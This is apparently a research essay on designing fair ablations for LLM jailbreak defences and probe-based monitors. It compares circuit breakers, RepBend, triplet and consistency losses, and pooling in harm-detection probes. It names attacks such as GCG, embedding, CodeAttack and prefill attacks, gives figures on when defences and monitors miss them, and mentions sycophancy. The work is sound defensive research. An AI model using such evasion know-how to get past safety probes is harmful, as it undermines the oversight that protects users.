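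A baseline sometimes has two official sets of settings. For a defence called CRL, the defaults in the released code garbled 100% of harmless replies on Mistral, while the settings printed in the CRL paper garbled 33.6%. Wertheizer and colleagues sensibly reported results for the paper's settings. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, still fell from 57.8% to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. Beating that model shows that those settings failed in this experiment, but it is weak evidence against the idea behind CRL.

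Using the printed settings doesn't guarantee the same model either. Chua, Wu and colleagues (*HARC*, 2026) and Wertheizer and colleagues each retrained a defence called RepBend. Both groups trained their Llama version for 450 steps with the same learning rate and the same three main loss weights. One RepBend model refused 3.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and the other refused 87.8%.

| Refusals on XSTest | Wertheizer and colleagues (Llama-3-8B) | Chua and colleagues (Llama-3.1-8B) |
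| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 4.0% | 11.3% |
| RepBend | 3.2% | 87.8% |

The first row suggests that the judges differ somewhat, but not by enough to explain the last row. The gap there could come from the base models, which are different releases of Llama, or from the code, which may also differ. Chua and colleagues mention the official repositories but say they re-implemented the methods from the papers because the original training script didn't work with their software versions. A reader who saw only one of the two papers would form a firm and possibly wrong opinion of RepBend.

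This limits what we can conclude from retrained recipes. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and usefulness in the earlier defences is "not a tuning artifact", because it appears on more than one model. But they report only one configuration per defence and model, while they chose the main weight in their own loss separately for each model. Their results show that these recipes have the trade-off on this data. Showing that the methods themselves have it would require retuning them and finding that the trade-off remains.

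### The recipe retuned for a new model

Retuning is hard to avoid when the baseline is applied to a model its developers never tried. HARC trains a model so that its internal signals for "this is harmful" and "refuse" become active together. Chua and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with circuit breakers as one of the baselines. The published circuit-breaker recipe for Llama-3 worked on Llama but under-trained on Qwen, where the loss levelled off and the attacks remained nearly as effective as before, so they raised three settings for Qwen.

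| Circuit breakers in the HARC comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | 10 | 32 |
| Training steps | 150 | 500 |
| Examples per step | 16 | 64 |
| Examples processed in total | 2,400 | 32,000 |
| Average harmfulness, no defence | 43.0 | 63.2 |
| Average harmfulness, circuit breakers | 12.0 | 50.9 |

Each harmfulness figure is an average over four attacks. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows these grades rescaled to 0–100, so a partly harmful reply counts partially. Chua and colleagues call this average an attack success rate, although it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded.

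Even with 13 times as many examples, circuit breakers helped Qwen much less than they helped Llama. On one attack, DeepInception, the score rose from 63.7 to 64.7.

The changes may involve less tuning than they seem to. If this α is the constant in the published loss, it multiplies both the rerouting term and the retain term, so raising it makes the whole loss 3.2 times larger without changing the balance between them. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, mostly cancels out the overall size of the loss, so nearly all of the changes' effect probably came from the longer training and larger batches.

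The target layers also stayed at 10 and 20, although Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28. Layer 20 is therefore 63% of the way through Llama and 71% of the way through Qwen. Chua and colleagues also tried layers 9 and 24, which didn't solve the problem, but the Qwen layers at the same relative depths as Llama's 10 and 20 would be about 9 and 18.

Still, the HARC paper describes its changes, so readers can judge the comparison. HARC scored 13.3 on Qwen, against 50.9 for a version of circuit breakers that had been retuned to try to improve it (lower is better). For RepBend, the paper describes no retuning beyond using the step count from RepBend's own paper for each model. On Qwen, RepBend refused every harmless request in both over-refusal tests. It also had the lowest harmfulness score of all the methods tested on that model, 1.9, as expected from a model that refuses everything. So one results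 table can include a baseline that was retuned and another that was run as published.

The training data also still differed. HARC learned from the harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had released with circuit breakers. According to the HARC paper's appendix, the circuit-breaker baseline instead used the adversarial part of another dataset, WildJailbreak, as its harmful text. The appendix calls this the original mixture, but Zou and colleagues had generated their own examples. Retuning the steps and batch size doesn't fix this mismatch. However many settings a researcher tunes for the baseline, the paper has to report both the settings and the data.

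### When the baseline does worse than no defence

A baseline that makes the model less safe than it was with no defence is a warning sign. Chu and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training. They find the parts of the network that seem to detect harmful requests or produce refusals, and multiply their weights by a constant. They compared their defence with circuit breakers on 100 GCG prompts. The table gives the share of responses the judge considered safe.

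| | Llama-3 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84% | 44% |
| Circuit breakers | 65% | 74% |
| Weight scaling | 99% | 87% |

In Chu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, circuit breakers appear to have more than doubled the attack success rate, from 16% to 35%. On the same model, Zou and colleagues reported a tenfold reduction averaged over their attacks, and the retrained version in the AnchorRep comparison blocked every direct GCG attack. Chu and colleagues interpret their result as a weakness of circuit breakers, but they don't say whether they used the released weights or trained their own. They also describe the method as mapping attacks to a predefined refusal direction, which the published loss doesn't include.

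The drop to 65% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because five repeated runs of undefended Llama-3 in the same paper averaged 80.2% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. But another table in the paper lists the undefended model at 72%, which would make the deficit 7 points instead of 19.

Before publishing a result like this, a researcher should confirm that the defence is running. For circuit breakers, they can check this directly by comparing the defended model's activations with the original model's on harmful text from outside the training set. The cosine similarity should be far below 1 at the target layers. If it's still close to 1, the adapter didn't load or didn't learn. Repeating one of the original paper's tests takes longer but catches more errors in the baseline's reimplementation.

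All arms also need the same test requests, and the paper has to report which model the attack was optimised against. Chu and colleagues seem to have used fixed attack prompts in this comparison. Their scaled Mistral scored 87%, the same as on the fixed prompts in their main results, but only 62% when they regenerated the attack against it. Prompts that weren't optimised against the circuit-breaker model should be easier for it to resist, which makes the 65% harder to explain.

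The judge may also be at fault. Chu and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and checked it against a human on a blind sample of 100 responses. For the undefended models, Llama-Guard rated 63% of the responses safe and the human 68%. For the models with scaled weights, the figures were 78% and 94%. Llama-Guard was therefore stricter than the human, especially on the models with scaled weights. The sample contained no circuit-breaker responses, so it doesn't show how accurately Llama-Guard rates them, and Llama-Guard could easily misclassify the broken text that this defence often produces. Checking by hand 50 of the responses that Llama-Guard marked unsafe would take about an hour.

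The last item is the chat template, the set of special markers placed around each turn of a conversation, which differs between model families. If a marker is missing or misplaced, the model may refuse fewer requests, and its activations may no longer resemble those the defence was trained on. The easiest check is to print the exact text that enters the model in each arm, including any system prompt, and compare.

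If the baseline passes all of these checks, its bad score may well be real. Safety training can backfire against particular attacks. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on refusals with an ordinary loss, harmfulness fell sharply on three attacks but rose from 35.0 to 45.5 on CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a piece of code to complete. Qwen showed the same pattern, with harmfulness on CodeAttack rising from 41.7 to 50.5. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals as a side effect, as it did in the replay experiment. A researcher who has made the checks should publish the bad score and describe the checks, since a real failure of a well-known defence is worth knowing about.

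### The bridging arm

All the retrained baselines above have the same problem, which is that nobody can tell how much of their behaviour comes from the new code. A bridging arm addresses this. It is a copy of the baseline, trained inside the new codebase, that the researcher has checked against the original before changing anything. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the released weights through the new evaluation.
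2. Retrain the baseline in the new codebase, with the original model, data and settings.
3. Compare the two on ASR, over-refusal and the quality of ordinary replies, and decide beforehand how close they have to be.
4. Once they match, start from the retrained copy and change one factor at a time.

Suppose that in the running example the released weights have an ASR of 20% in the new evaluation, but the retrained copy has 15%. Then 5 of the 14 points come from the codebase or from something unrecorded in the original training. The loss, the features and the compute can account for only the other 9. Without the bridging arm, the paper would attribute all 14 points to its own changes.

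The researcher should then look for the cause, and can use the same method, swapping in the original data, training script or software versions one at a time. If the gap remains, the factor-by-factor comparison has to start from 15%, and the paper should report both figures.

Matching the published attack success rate (ASR) is not enough to show that a baseline has been reproduced correctly. The circuit breakers that garbled 77.1% of replies had an ASR of 0% against direct GCG attacks, so on ASR alone they would have passed as a successful copy of almost any strong defence.

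When the new work uses a different model, the bridge should be run on the original one. If the code works there but the baseline fails on the new model, the recipe probably doesn't suit the new model. Chua and colleagues' circuit breakers cut harmfulness on Llama-3.1 from 43.0 to 12.0 and hardly changed refusals on XSTest, which suggests that their code was sound and that the recipe caused the trouble on Qwen. This is only a partial bridge, because the base model was Llama-3.1 instead of Llama-3, the harmful text was different, and the comparison doesn't include results for the released weights.

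The bridging arm and the new defence should also use the same training script, with the loss, features and amount of training as settings. Separate scripts tend to develop unintended differences, such as the mismatched batches and update counts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found in one of their four arms.

If a baseline has no released weights, the researcher can only check a reproduction against the published numbers. That means recreating the original evaluation as well as the training, starting with an evaluation of the undefended model. If the undefended model's score doesn't match the published one, the researcher can't tell whether a mismatch in the defended model comes from the training or the evaluation.

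Released weights should keep their own row in the final results, even after a successful bridge. They need no further training, and including them would reveal if a new defence beats every retrained baseline in the paper but loses to the model that anyone can download.

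## Isolating the loss function

Once the retrained baseline matches the original, the loss function is a natural first factor to change, because it is often what the new paper claims to have improved. The test needs two arms: the retrained baseline and a copy of it that minimises the new loss. Everything else should stay the same:

- the training examples and their order;
- the layers and token positions that the loss reads;
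- the weights that training may change, such as LoRA adapters of the same size in the same layers;
- the amount of training.

In the running example, these are the arms with ASRs of 20% and 18%.

The data can matter as much as the loss. Zou and colleagues changed parts of the circuit-breaker data on Llama-3 while keeping the loss fixed. Their full recipe had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.5% over six attacks. Removing the harmful answers that get past the model's refusals raised the ASR to 5.8%. Removing the extra refusal examples from the retain set lowered it to 0.6% but also made the model less capable. A researcher who introduced a new loss and a new dataset together could easily attribute a difference of this size to the loss.

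### Loss scale and the balance between terms

Keeping the hyperparameters fixed is harder to justify. These are settings a researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's weights) and the coefficient on each term of the loss. The baseline's developers chose them for the baseline's loss, and the same values can have quite different effects with another loss.

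A small calculation shows why. Suppose a single number x describes how far training has pushed the model, from x = 0, where nothing has changed, to x = 1, where the harmful states are fully broken. Harmless text passes through the same model weights, so performance on it gets worse as x grows. Let the loss on harmful text be (1 − x)² and the retain loss be x², with coefficients a and b. The total loss, a(1 − x)² + bx², is lowest at x = a/(a + b).

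| a | b | Final x | Loss on harmful text | Retain loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the first term by ten makes the defence look far stronger and more than triples the damage to harmless text. Multiplying both terms by ten doesn't change where training ends up. AdamW wouldn't correct the imbalance in the second row, because it adjusts only for the overall size of the loss.

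Changing the loss can easily change a term's effective weight by a factor of ten without anyone intending it. If every activation doubles in length, the cosine between two of them stays the same, the L2 distance doubles and the squared L2 distance quadruples. The gradients also differ. For an activation of length ‖h‖, the gradient of the cosine has a length of at most 1/‖h‖, while the gradient of the L2 distance has a length of 1. With activations of length 50, replacing a cosine term with an L2 term at the same weight therefore makes the term's gradient at least 50 times larger relative to that of the retain loss. Activation lengths also vary between layers and models, so a weight that suits one layer may not suit another.

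### Comparing curves instead of points

A fairer test is to train with each loss at several weights and compare the trade-offs between safety and usefulness. Suppose the old loss gives an ASR of 20% with 4% over-refusal, and the new loss gives 18% with 7% (these over-refusal rates are also invented). The new loss stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests, and the old loss might do the same at a higher weight. If the old loss can reach an ASR of 17% at 7% over-refusal, the new loss is worse, even though it had the lower ASR in the original comparison.

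To find out, the researcher can:

1. Train each loss with the weight on its harmful-text term at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 times the default, leaving the retain weight alone.
2. Plot ASR against over-refusal for all ten arms, counting garbled replies to harmless requests as refusals.
3. Compare the two losses at the same over-refusal rate.
4. Extend the range if the most useful part of either curve lies at its edge.

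Training ten arms takes a little over three hours at 20 minutes per run, the time circuit breakers needed. If one loss's curve lies below the other's throughout, that loss is better on this test. If the curves cross, the better loss depends on how many false refusals the user can accept, and a paper should show both curves. When a loss has no retain term, varying the learning rate or the number of steps can trace the curve instead.

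### Cosine and random targets in circuit breakers

The original circuit-breaker paper contains a loss ablation that shows how much can depend on such settings. Zou and colleagues tried three replacements for their cosine loss, all of which pull the activations on harmful text towards a random vector:

- **RMU**, adapted from a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, minimises ‖rep_cb − c·r‖₂. The random vector r stays fixed throughout training and c is a constant that sets the length of the target.
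- **RandP** draws a new random vector with positive entries at every step and compares directions only, after scaling both vectors to length 1.
- **RandC** does the same with random vectors centred on zero.

The table gives the average ASR over six attacks.

| Loss | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine (circuit breakers) | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| RMU | did not converge | 2.8% |
| RandP | 9.7% | 6.1% |
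| RandC | did not converge | not reported |

On Llama-3, the cosine loss does best. It beats RandP by 7 points with the same MT-Bench conversation score of 8.0, and the other two losses failed to train. On Mistral, both random targets have a lower ASR than the cosine loss. RMU also has a lower MT-Bench score, 7.1 against 7.5, so its lower ASR may only reflect a larger change to the model. A curve of ASR against MT-Bench score would show whether the cosine loss would do better than RMU if it also lowered MT-Bench by 0.4 points.

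The two failures on Llama-3 mean different things. RandC probably can't work at any setting. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors centred on zero are nearly at right angles, so each step pulls the activations in an unrelated direction and the pulls cancel out. RandP's vectors are positive, so they share a general direction. If their entries are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine between any two is about 0.75, which gives RandP a roughly stable target even though it draws a new vector each time.

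RMU doesn't have this flaw, since its target never moves, and the Mistral result shows that it can train. Zou and colleagues write that this type of loss "requires extensive tuning" of the constant c, but they don't report which values they tried on Llama-3. They also describe the target as having a large norm in one part of the paper and as a unit vector in another, which makes a big difference to an L2 distance. The failed arm shows that RMU didn't work on Llama-3 with the settings they used. That is some evidence for their claim that the cosine loss is more stable, because a loss that works without much tuning is easier to use, but it doesn't show that a tuned RMU would stop fewer attacks.

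An arm that doesn't converge has no attack success rate (ASR), so researchers shouldn't report it as a loss that scored badly. They should try a range of target lengths and learning rates. If every run fails, they can report the number of runs and the settings tried.

### The triplet loss, one term at a time

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) built a series of ablation arms between a loss like the circuit-breaker one and their own. They argued that the circuit-breaker loss lacks two useful effects. It doesn't group the activations on different harmful texts together, which would encourage uniform replies such as refusals, and it doesn't separate them from the activations on harmless text.

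Their method does both with a triplet loss, which developers of face recognition used for placing photos of the same person close together. A triplet consists of an anchor, a positive example that should be close to it and a negative example that should be further away. The loss is zero when the negative is at least a fixed margin further from the anchor than the positive is.

Let h and h′ be the original and new activations on a harmful example, b and b′ the same for a harmless one, and m the average of the new harmful activations in the batch. The loss has three parts:

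- L_harmful = ReLU(d(h′, m) − d(h′, h) + 1500)
- L_benign = ReLU(d(b′, b) − d(b′, m) + 500)
- L_KL = the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on harmless text, which is zero when they are identical.

L_harmful pulls harmful activations towards their average and away from their old values. L_benign keeps harmless activations near their old values and away from the harmful average. Training averages both terms over the batch and minimises 0.5·L_benign + 0.4·L_harmful + 0.9·L_KL. The distance d is an even mix of L2 and cosine distance.

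Simko and colleagues trained on 10,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat and 10,000 harmful examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. They read activations from layers 20 to 31 and trained LoRA adapters for 1,100 steps. They used the released weights for circuit breakers and RepBend, an earlier defence that also pushes harmful activations away from their original values.

Their ablation has four arms:

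- **A1** pushes harmful activations away from their old values and keeps harmless ones near theirs.
- **A2** also pulls harmful activations together, which makes it similar to RepBend.
- **A3** also pushes harmless activations away from the harmful average, which completes the triplet loss.
- **A4** adds adversarial training, in which a small module learns to tamper with the activations and supplies harder harmful examples, so it uses more compute as well.

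The table shows results on Llama-3-8B for GCG and for embedding attacks, which optimise the numbers fed into the first layer instead of words. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two judges.

| Arm | Embedding ASR (StrongREJECT) | Embedding ASR (HarmBench) | GCG ASR (HarmBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers, released | 29.3% | 90.2% | 2.9% |
| RepBend, released | 39.0% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
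| A1 | 22.0% | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| A2 | 7.3% | 78.0% | 1.4% |
| A3 | 12.2% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| A4 | 4.9% | 75.6% | 0.0% |

The main result is a drop in failure rate from 29.3% for circuit breakers to 4.9% for A4, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge. The embedding attacks covered only 41 harmful requests, so counts are easier to follow than percentages. Circuit breakers failed on 12 requests, A1 on 9, A2 on 3, A3 on 5 and A4 on 2. If we add the changes in this order, pulling harmful activations together accounts for half or somewhat more of the 24-point improvement.

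Simko and colleagues conclude that the ablation shows the importance of the term that separates harmless from harmful activations, but the evidence is thin. Adding this term in A3 raised failures on embedding attacks from 3 to 5 according to one judge and lowered them from 32 to 27 according to the other. On GCG, it changed the result by about one request. They also cite a measure of how consistently the defence shifts activations when harmful text is translated or randomly capitalised, which rose from 0.78 to 0.80 with L2 distance. But the loss acts directly on those activations, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that fewer attacks succeed.

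### What arm A1 supports

A1 performed much like the released circuit breakers. The two differed by three requests on embedding attacks and by about three on GCG, in opposite directions. Simko and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two losses correspond. A1 also serves as a rough bridging arm, because its result suggests that their data and training pipeline don't produce a much stronger defence by themselves. A1 and A3 used that same pipeline, with the same data, layers and number of steps, so the improvements from A1 to A3 are better evidence for the loss than any comparison with the released weights.

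However, A1 isn't circuit breakers with new code. It differs from the released model in several ways:

| | Circuit breakers, released | A1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful text | Generated by Zou and colleagues | WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak |
| Layers | 10 and 20 | 20 to 31 |
| Training steps | 150 | 1,100 |
| Distance on harmful text | Cosine | Mix of L2 and cosine |
| KL term | No | Yes |
| Weights on the terms | Shift during training | Fixed |

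The two distance terms differ more than they appear to. Cosine distance can't exceed 2, so a mix of cosine and L2 distance that has to reach a margin of 1,500 must get nearly all of it from L2. Circuit breakers stop pushing once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, whereas A1 keeps pushing until they are very far apart, in any direction.

Similar scores can therefore come from several differences that cancel out. For example, the KL term protects the model's answers to harmless text and might allow stronger training pressure on harmful text, while the new data might suit this loss less well. Two more arms would help separate these effects. One would use the exact circuit-breaker loss in the new pipeline, and the other would add only the KL term to that setup.

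Even the steps from A1 to A3 change more than the names of the terms suggest. In A1, the harmful part of the loss reaches zero once the new activations are 1,500 away from the old ones. In A2, it reaches zero only once they are 1,500 further from their old values than from the harmful average, so the same margin requires the activations to move further. The benign part is a distance plus 500 in A1 and A2, so it never reaches zero. In A3, it reaches zero once the benign activations are 500 closer to their old values than to the harmful average, and then only the KL term preserves the model's behaviour on benign text. Tuning the margins separately for each arm would show how much of the difference between arms is due to these margin effects.

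The four arms had about equal general ability, as each scored within 1.6 points of the undefended model's 75.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the study reports no over-refusal rates, so readers can't tell whether one arm blocks more harmless requests than the others.

One passage in the appendix also says A1 lacks the term that keeps harmless activations near their old values, but the printed equation and the main text both include it. Without that term, A1 would hardly resemble circuit breakers, so anyone repeating the ablation should follow the equation.

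### Training on outputs or on activations

The losses so far all act on activations, which raises the question of whether this works better than training the model to give the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In consistency training, a model learns to answer a prompt that has a misleading addition as it would answer the prompt alone. They made versions of each harmful request (the clean prompt) with a jailbreak around it (wrapped prompts). They kept the pairs where the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model.

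They compared two losses:

- **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** records the model's own answer y to the clean prompt and trains the model to give it to the wrapped one. The loss is −log p(y | wrapped prompt).
- **Activation consistency training (ACT)** trains the activations on the wrapped prompt to match the original model's activations on the clean one. The loss is the squared L2 distance, averaged over all layers and the matching token positions.

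Both methods changed only the weights in the attention layers. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and kept the run that best combined safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests that the model answered.

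| Model | ASR: none / ACT / BCT | Harmless answered: none / ACT / BCT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1% | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5% | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7% | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0% | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9% | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1% |

On every model, BCT stopped many more jailbreaks than ACT but also blocked more harmless requests. From the table alone, the two losses could lie on the same tradeoff curve between stopping jailbreaks and allowing harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues also plotted all their Gemini runs on the validation data, and that plot makes a shared curve less likely. ACT did little to lower the attack success rate (ASR) at any learning rate they tried, while some BCT runs gave milder protection with fewer refusals.

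The comparison doesn't isolate the loss completely, because the two losses are computed on different tokens. BCT uses the answer, while ACT uses only the last stretch of the prompt that the clean and wrapped versions share, since training on all positions made the model unstable. If a jailbreak adds text at the end, that stretch may be a single end marker. Some of ACT's weakness may therefore come from the choice of tokens.

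The losses also needed very different weights, 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT. When either loss is used alone, AdamW should make its weight fairly unimportant, but the weights matter when the two are added together. Irpan and colleagues tried this combination on Gemini. Averaged over two sets of attacks, it had an ASR of 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone, with the same helpfulness. They suspect that BCT's gradient dominated ACT's. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about whether the two losses complement each other.

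On sycophancy, where the wrapped prompt contains a user's wrong opinion, the two losses did about equally well. Gemma 3 4B avoided the user's wrong answer 62.1% of the time without training, 73.3% with ACT and 74.0% with BCT. But BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, and ACT hardly lowered BCT's loss. Recording every loss in every arm, including the ones that arm doesn't minimise, takes little extra compute and shows whether two losses reach the same score in the same way.

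The study also found that changing the training data can change the results even when the loss function stays the same. One arm kept BCT's loss but took its target answers from an older model. On Gemma 3 4B, the ASR fell by about 30 points, from 33.7% to 3.9%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 92.4% to 81.9%.

The ranking of the two losses also depends on the threat. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) compared BCT and ACT with two new losses, one on attention patterns and one on activations inside each layer's feed-forward block. On jailbreaks, averaged over five models, the attention loss gave the largest gains and ACT was within its error bars, so BCT did not lead as it had in the earlier study. Only BCT worked against prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the answer, and it eliminated their effect.

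The other three losses contributed almost nothing to training on prefills. A likely reason is that a language model reads from left to right. The prompt comes before the prefill, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without it. A loss that compares those activations therefore starts at zero, and tuning would not fix this.

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma not to produce distressed-sounding replies after a user rejected its answers many times. BCT reduced these replies to almost none, but all three internal losses made them more common than in the untrained model.

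### Loss functions for a probe

Probes make the trade-off between safety and usefulness much easier to handle, because a probe outputs a score and the researcher can set the blocking threshold after training. The researcher can choose each arm's threshold to give the same over-refusal rate, and a single ASR per arm is then enough to compare them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic compared losses this way in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe gives each token a score z, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold. But each training label applies to a whole conversation. If a harmful and a harmless conversation start with the same words, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards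 a 50% probability of harm on those words, even though they contain nothing harmful.

Their solution has two parts. The probe first averages its scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. The loss then weights each position in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. If two positions in a harmful conversation have averaged scores of −4 and 3, the first gets 0.1% of the weight and the second 99.9%. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting puts nearly all of the penalty on the position with the highest score, where the probe is most wrong.

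Cunningham and colleagues tested this smoothed softmax loss against two others from earlier work on the same kind of classifier:

- **Cumulative maximum** uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position. This matches how the system works, because one high score is enough to stop the answer, but the gradient passes only through the highest-scoring token.
- **Annealed cumulative maximum** starts with the ordinary probability at each position and shifts gradually to the maximum during training, which gives more tokens a say at the start.

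All the probes had a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations from WildChat. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work was held out of the training data, the probe trained with the smoothed softmax loss had the lowest attack success rate of the three. All three losses included the averaging over tokens, so it can't explain the difference.

A separate two-by-two test varied the averaging and the softmax weighting. The probe with neither had the highest ASR, adding either one alone lowered it, and the probe with both had the lowest.

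This comparison changes almost nothing but the loss, although the 16-token window may favour the loss that won. Cunningham and colleagues found that this length worked best for their own loss, and a maximum, which reacts to a single high score, might do better with a longer window.

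## Isolating the probe features

The probe features are another of the three factors in the running example. They include the 16-token window, because it sets how the probe combines evidence from different tokens. At the baseline's compute, replacing the features lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 4 points with the old loss and by 8 points with the new loss. The features account for these reductions only if nothing else changed with them, and new features often come with a bigger probe or different training labels.

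A linear probe with pooling has the form

p(harmful) = σ(w · f(h) + b).

Here h holds the activations at the chosen layer, one vector for each token, and the pooling function f condenses them into a single vector. Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ turns the result into a probability. Two papers can both describe "a linear probe" and still differ in several ways:

- **Activations:** the layer and tokens that h comes from, and the way f pools them. Only these belong to the feature factor.
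- **Capacity:** how complicated a rule the probe can learn. On 4,096 activations, a linear probe has 4,097 trained numbers. Inserting a hidden layer of 64 units raises that to about 262,000.
- **Labels:** the person or model that decided which training examples are harmful.
- **Role:** whether the probe only monitors a finished model or also supplies a signal for training it.

### Controls and what they rule out

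Each of these controls tests a different rival explanation for a gain from new features.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
| --- | --- |
| The old features with the new loss | The new loss would have given the gain by itself |
| Random numbers of equal width in place of the added features | The probe did better only because it had more inputs |
| The added features, shuffled between examples | Inputs with the scale and correlations of real activations help even when they come from the wrong text |
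| A text-only classifier trained on the same labels | The labels did the work, and the activations weren't needed |
| A probe of equal capacity on another layer | Any layer would have done |

The running example already includes the first control, the arm with an ASR of 18%. Random and shuffled features are useful controls when the new features are added to the old ones. If the new features replace the old ones, shuffling leaves the probe with no useful information, and almost any real features will outperform the shuffled ones.

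For a loss without a probe, such as the circuit-breaker loss, a researcher can shuffle the targets instead. The loss then compares the new activations on each harmful text with the original activations on a different harmful text. If the ASR stays the same, the loss only needs target activations that are typical of harmful text.

In *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang studied probes that predict linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A high score might mean that the activations represent parts of speech, or that the probe has learned them word by word. To distinguish these, they trained an identical probe on a control task that gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can score well on this task only by memorising the words. They called the real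 score minus the control score the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so its high score mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise.

A researcher could run a similar test on a jailbreak probe by assigning random labels to 200 harmless topics, training the probe on conversations about them, and scoring it on new conversations about the same topics. If the bigger of two probes does much better on this test, some of its advantage on the real task may come from memorising topics.

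### Changing only the pooling

Pooling is the easiest feature to isolate, because a linear probe can keep the same weights when the pooling method changes. The score before σ is the same whether the probe averages the activations and then applies w, or applies w to every token and then averages the results. A researcher can therefore train one probe and change only how it combines token scores at test time.

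Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study of cheap monitors at Anthropic, made this comparison. They trained probes on Claude 3 Sonnet to detect prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The mean-token probe averages over the whole prompt. The exponential moving average (EMA) probe trains the same way, but at test time it computes a score s_t for each token and updates a running average,

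EMA_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · EMA_{t−1},

and takes the highest value as its result. Suppose 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The plain average is 0.104, about the same as for a harmless prompt, while the EMA gets close to 0.9 within a few tokens. The drawback is that a single stray token with a score of 0.9 lifts the EMA of a harmless prompt to 0.5.

The EMA probe performed between two separate text classifiers that use about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. The mean-token probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which uses 0.6% as much. Pooling accounts for the whole difference between the two probes.

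The same change had a mixed result at Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Every probe used activations from the same middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so differences in layer can't explain the results. They trained most of the probes on short prompts but also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

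| | Mean | Moving average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 3.0% |
| False alarms on long, ordinary coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| False alarms on harmless multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% |
| Weighted test error | 6.2% | 8.6% |

The moving average found nearly all the long attacks but had a higher overall error, because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack in the weighted error. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had compared their probes at equal false-alarm rates, whereas Kramár and colleagues set each threshold on validation data that contained no long prompts. A prompt's highest score tends to rise with its length, so a threshold that suits short prompts is probably too low for long ones. The two studies don't contradict each other, but reading only one would give the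 wrong idea of what a moving average contributes.

An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, showed the same pattern. It missed 87.9% of the long attacks and had no false alarms on the long coding prompts. Taking the maximum at test time instead eliminated the misses but raised false alarms to 44.0%. A compromise is to take attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keep the highest average. This missed 3.0% of the attacks and had 1.2% false alarms.

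Better training data can substitute for better pooling. When Kramár and colleagues trained the ordinary attention probe on long prompts too, it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%. Training this way cost 22 times as much, so the new pooling is still useful for keeping costs down.

The seed matters less here than the type of probe. Each type was trained with 100 seeds, and the one with the lowest validation error was kept. The best type's median seed had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Choosing the best seed typically lowered the error by another 0.3 percentage points.

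### More layers also mean a wider probe

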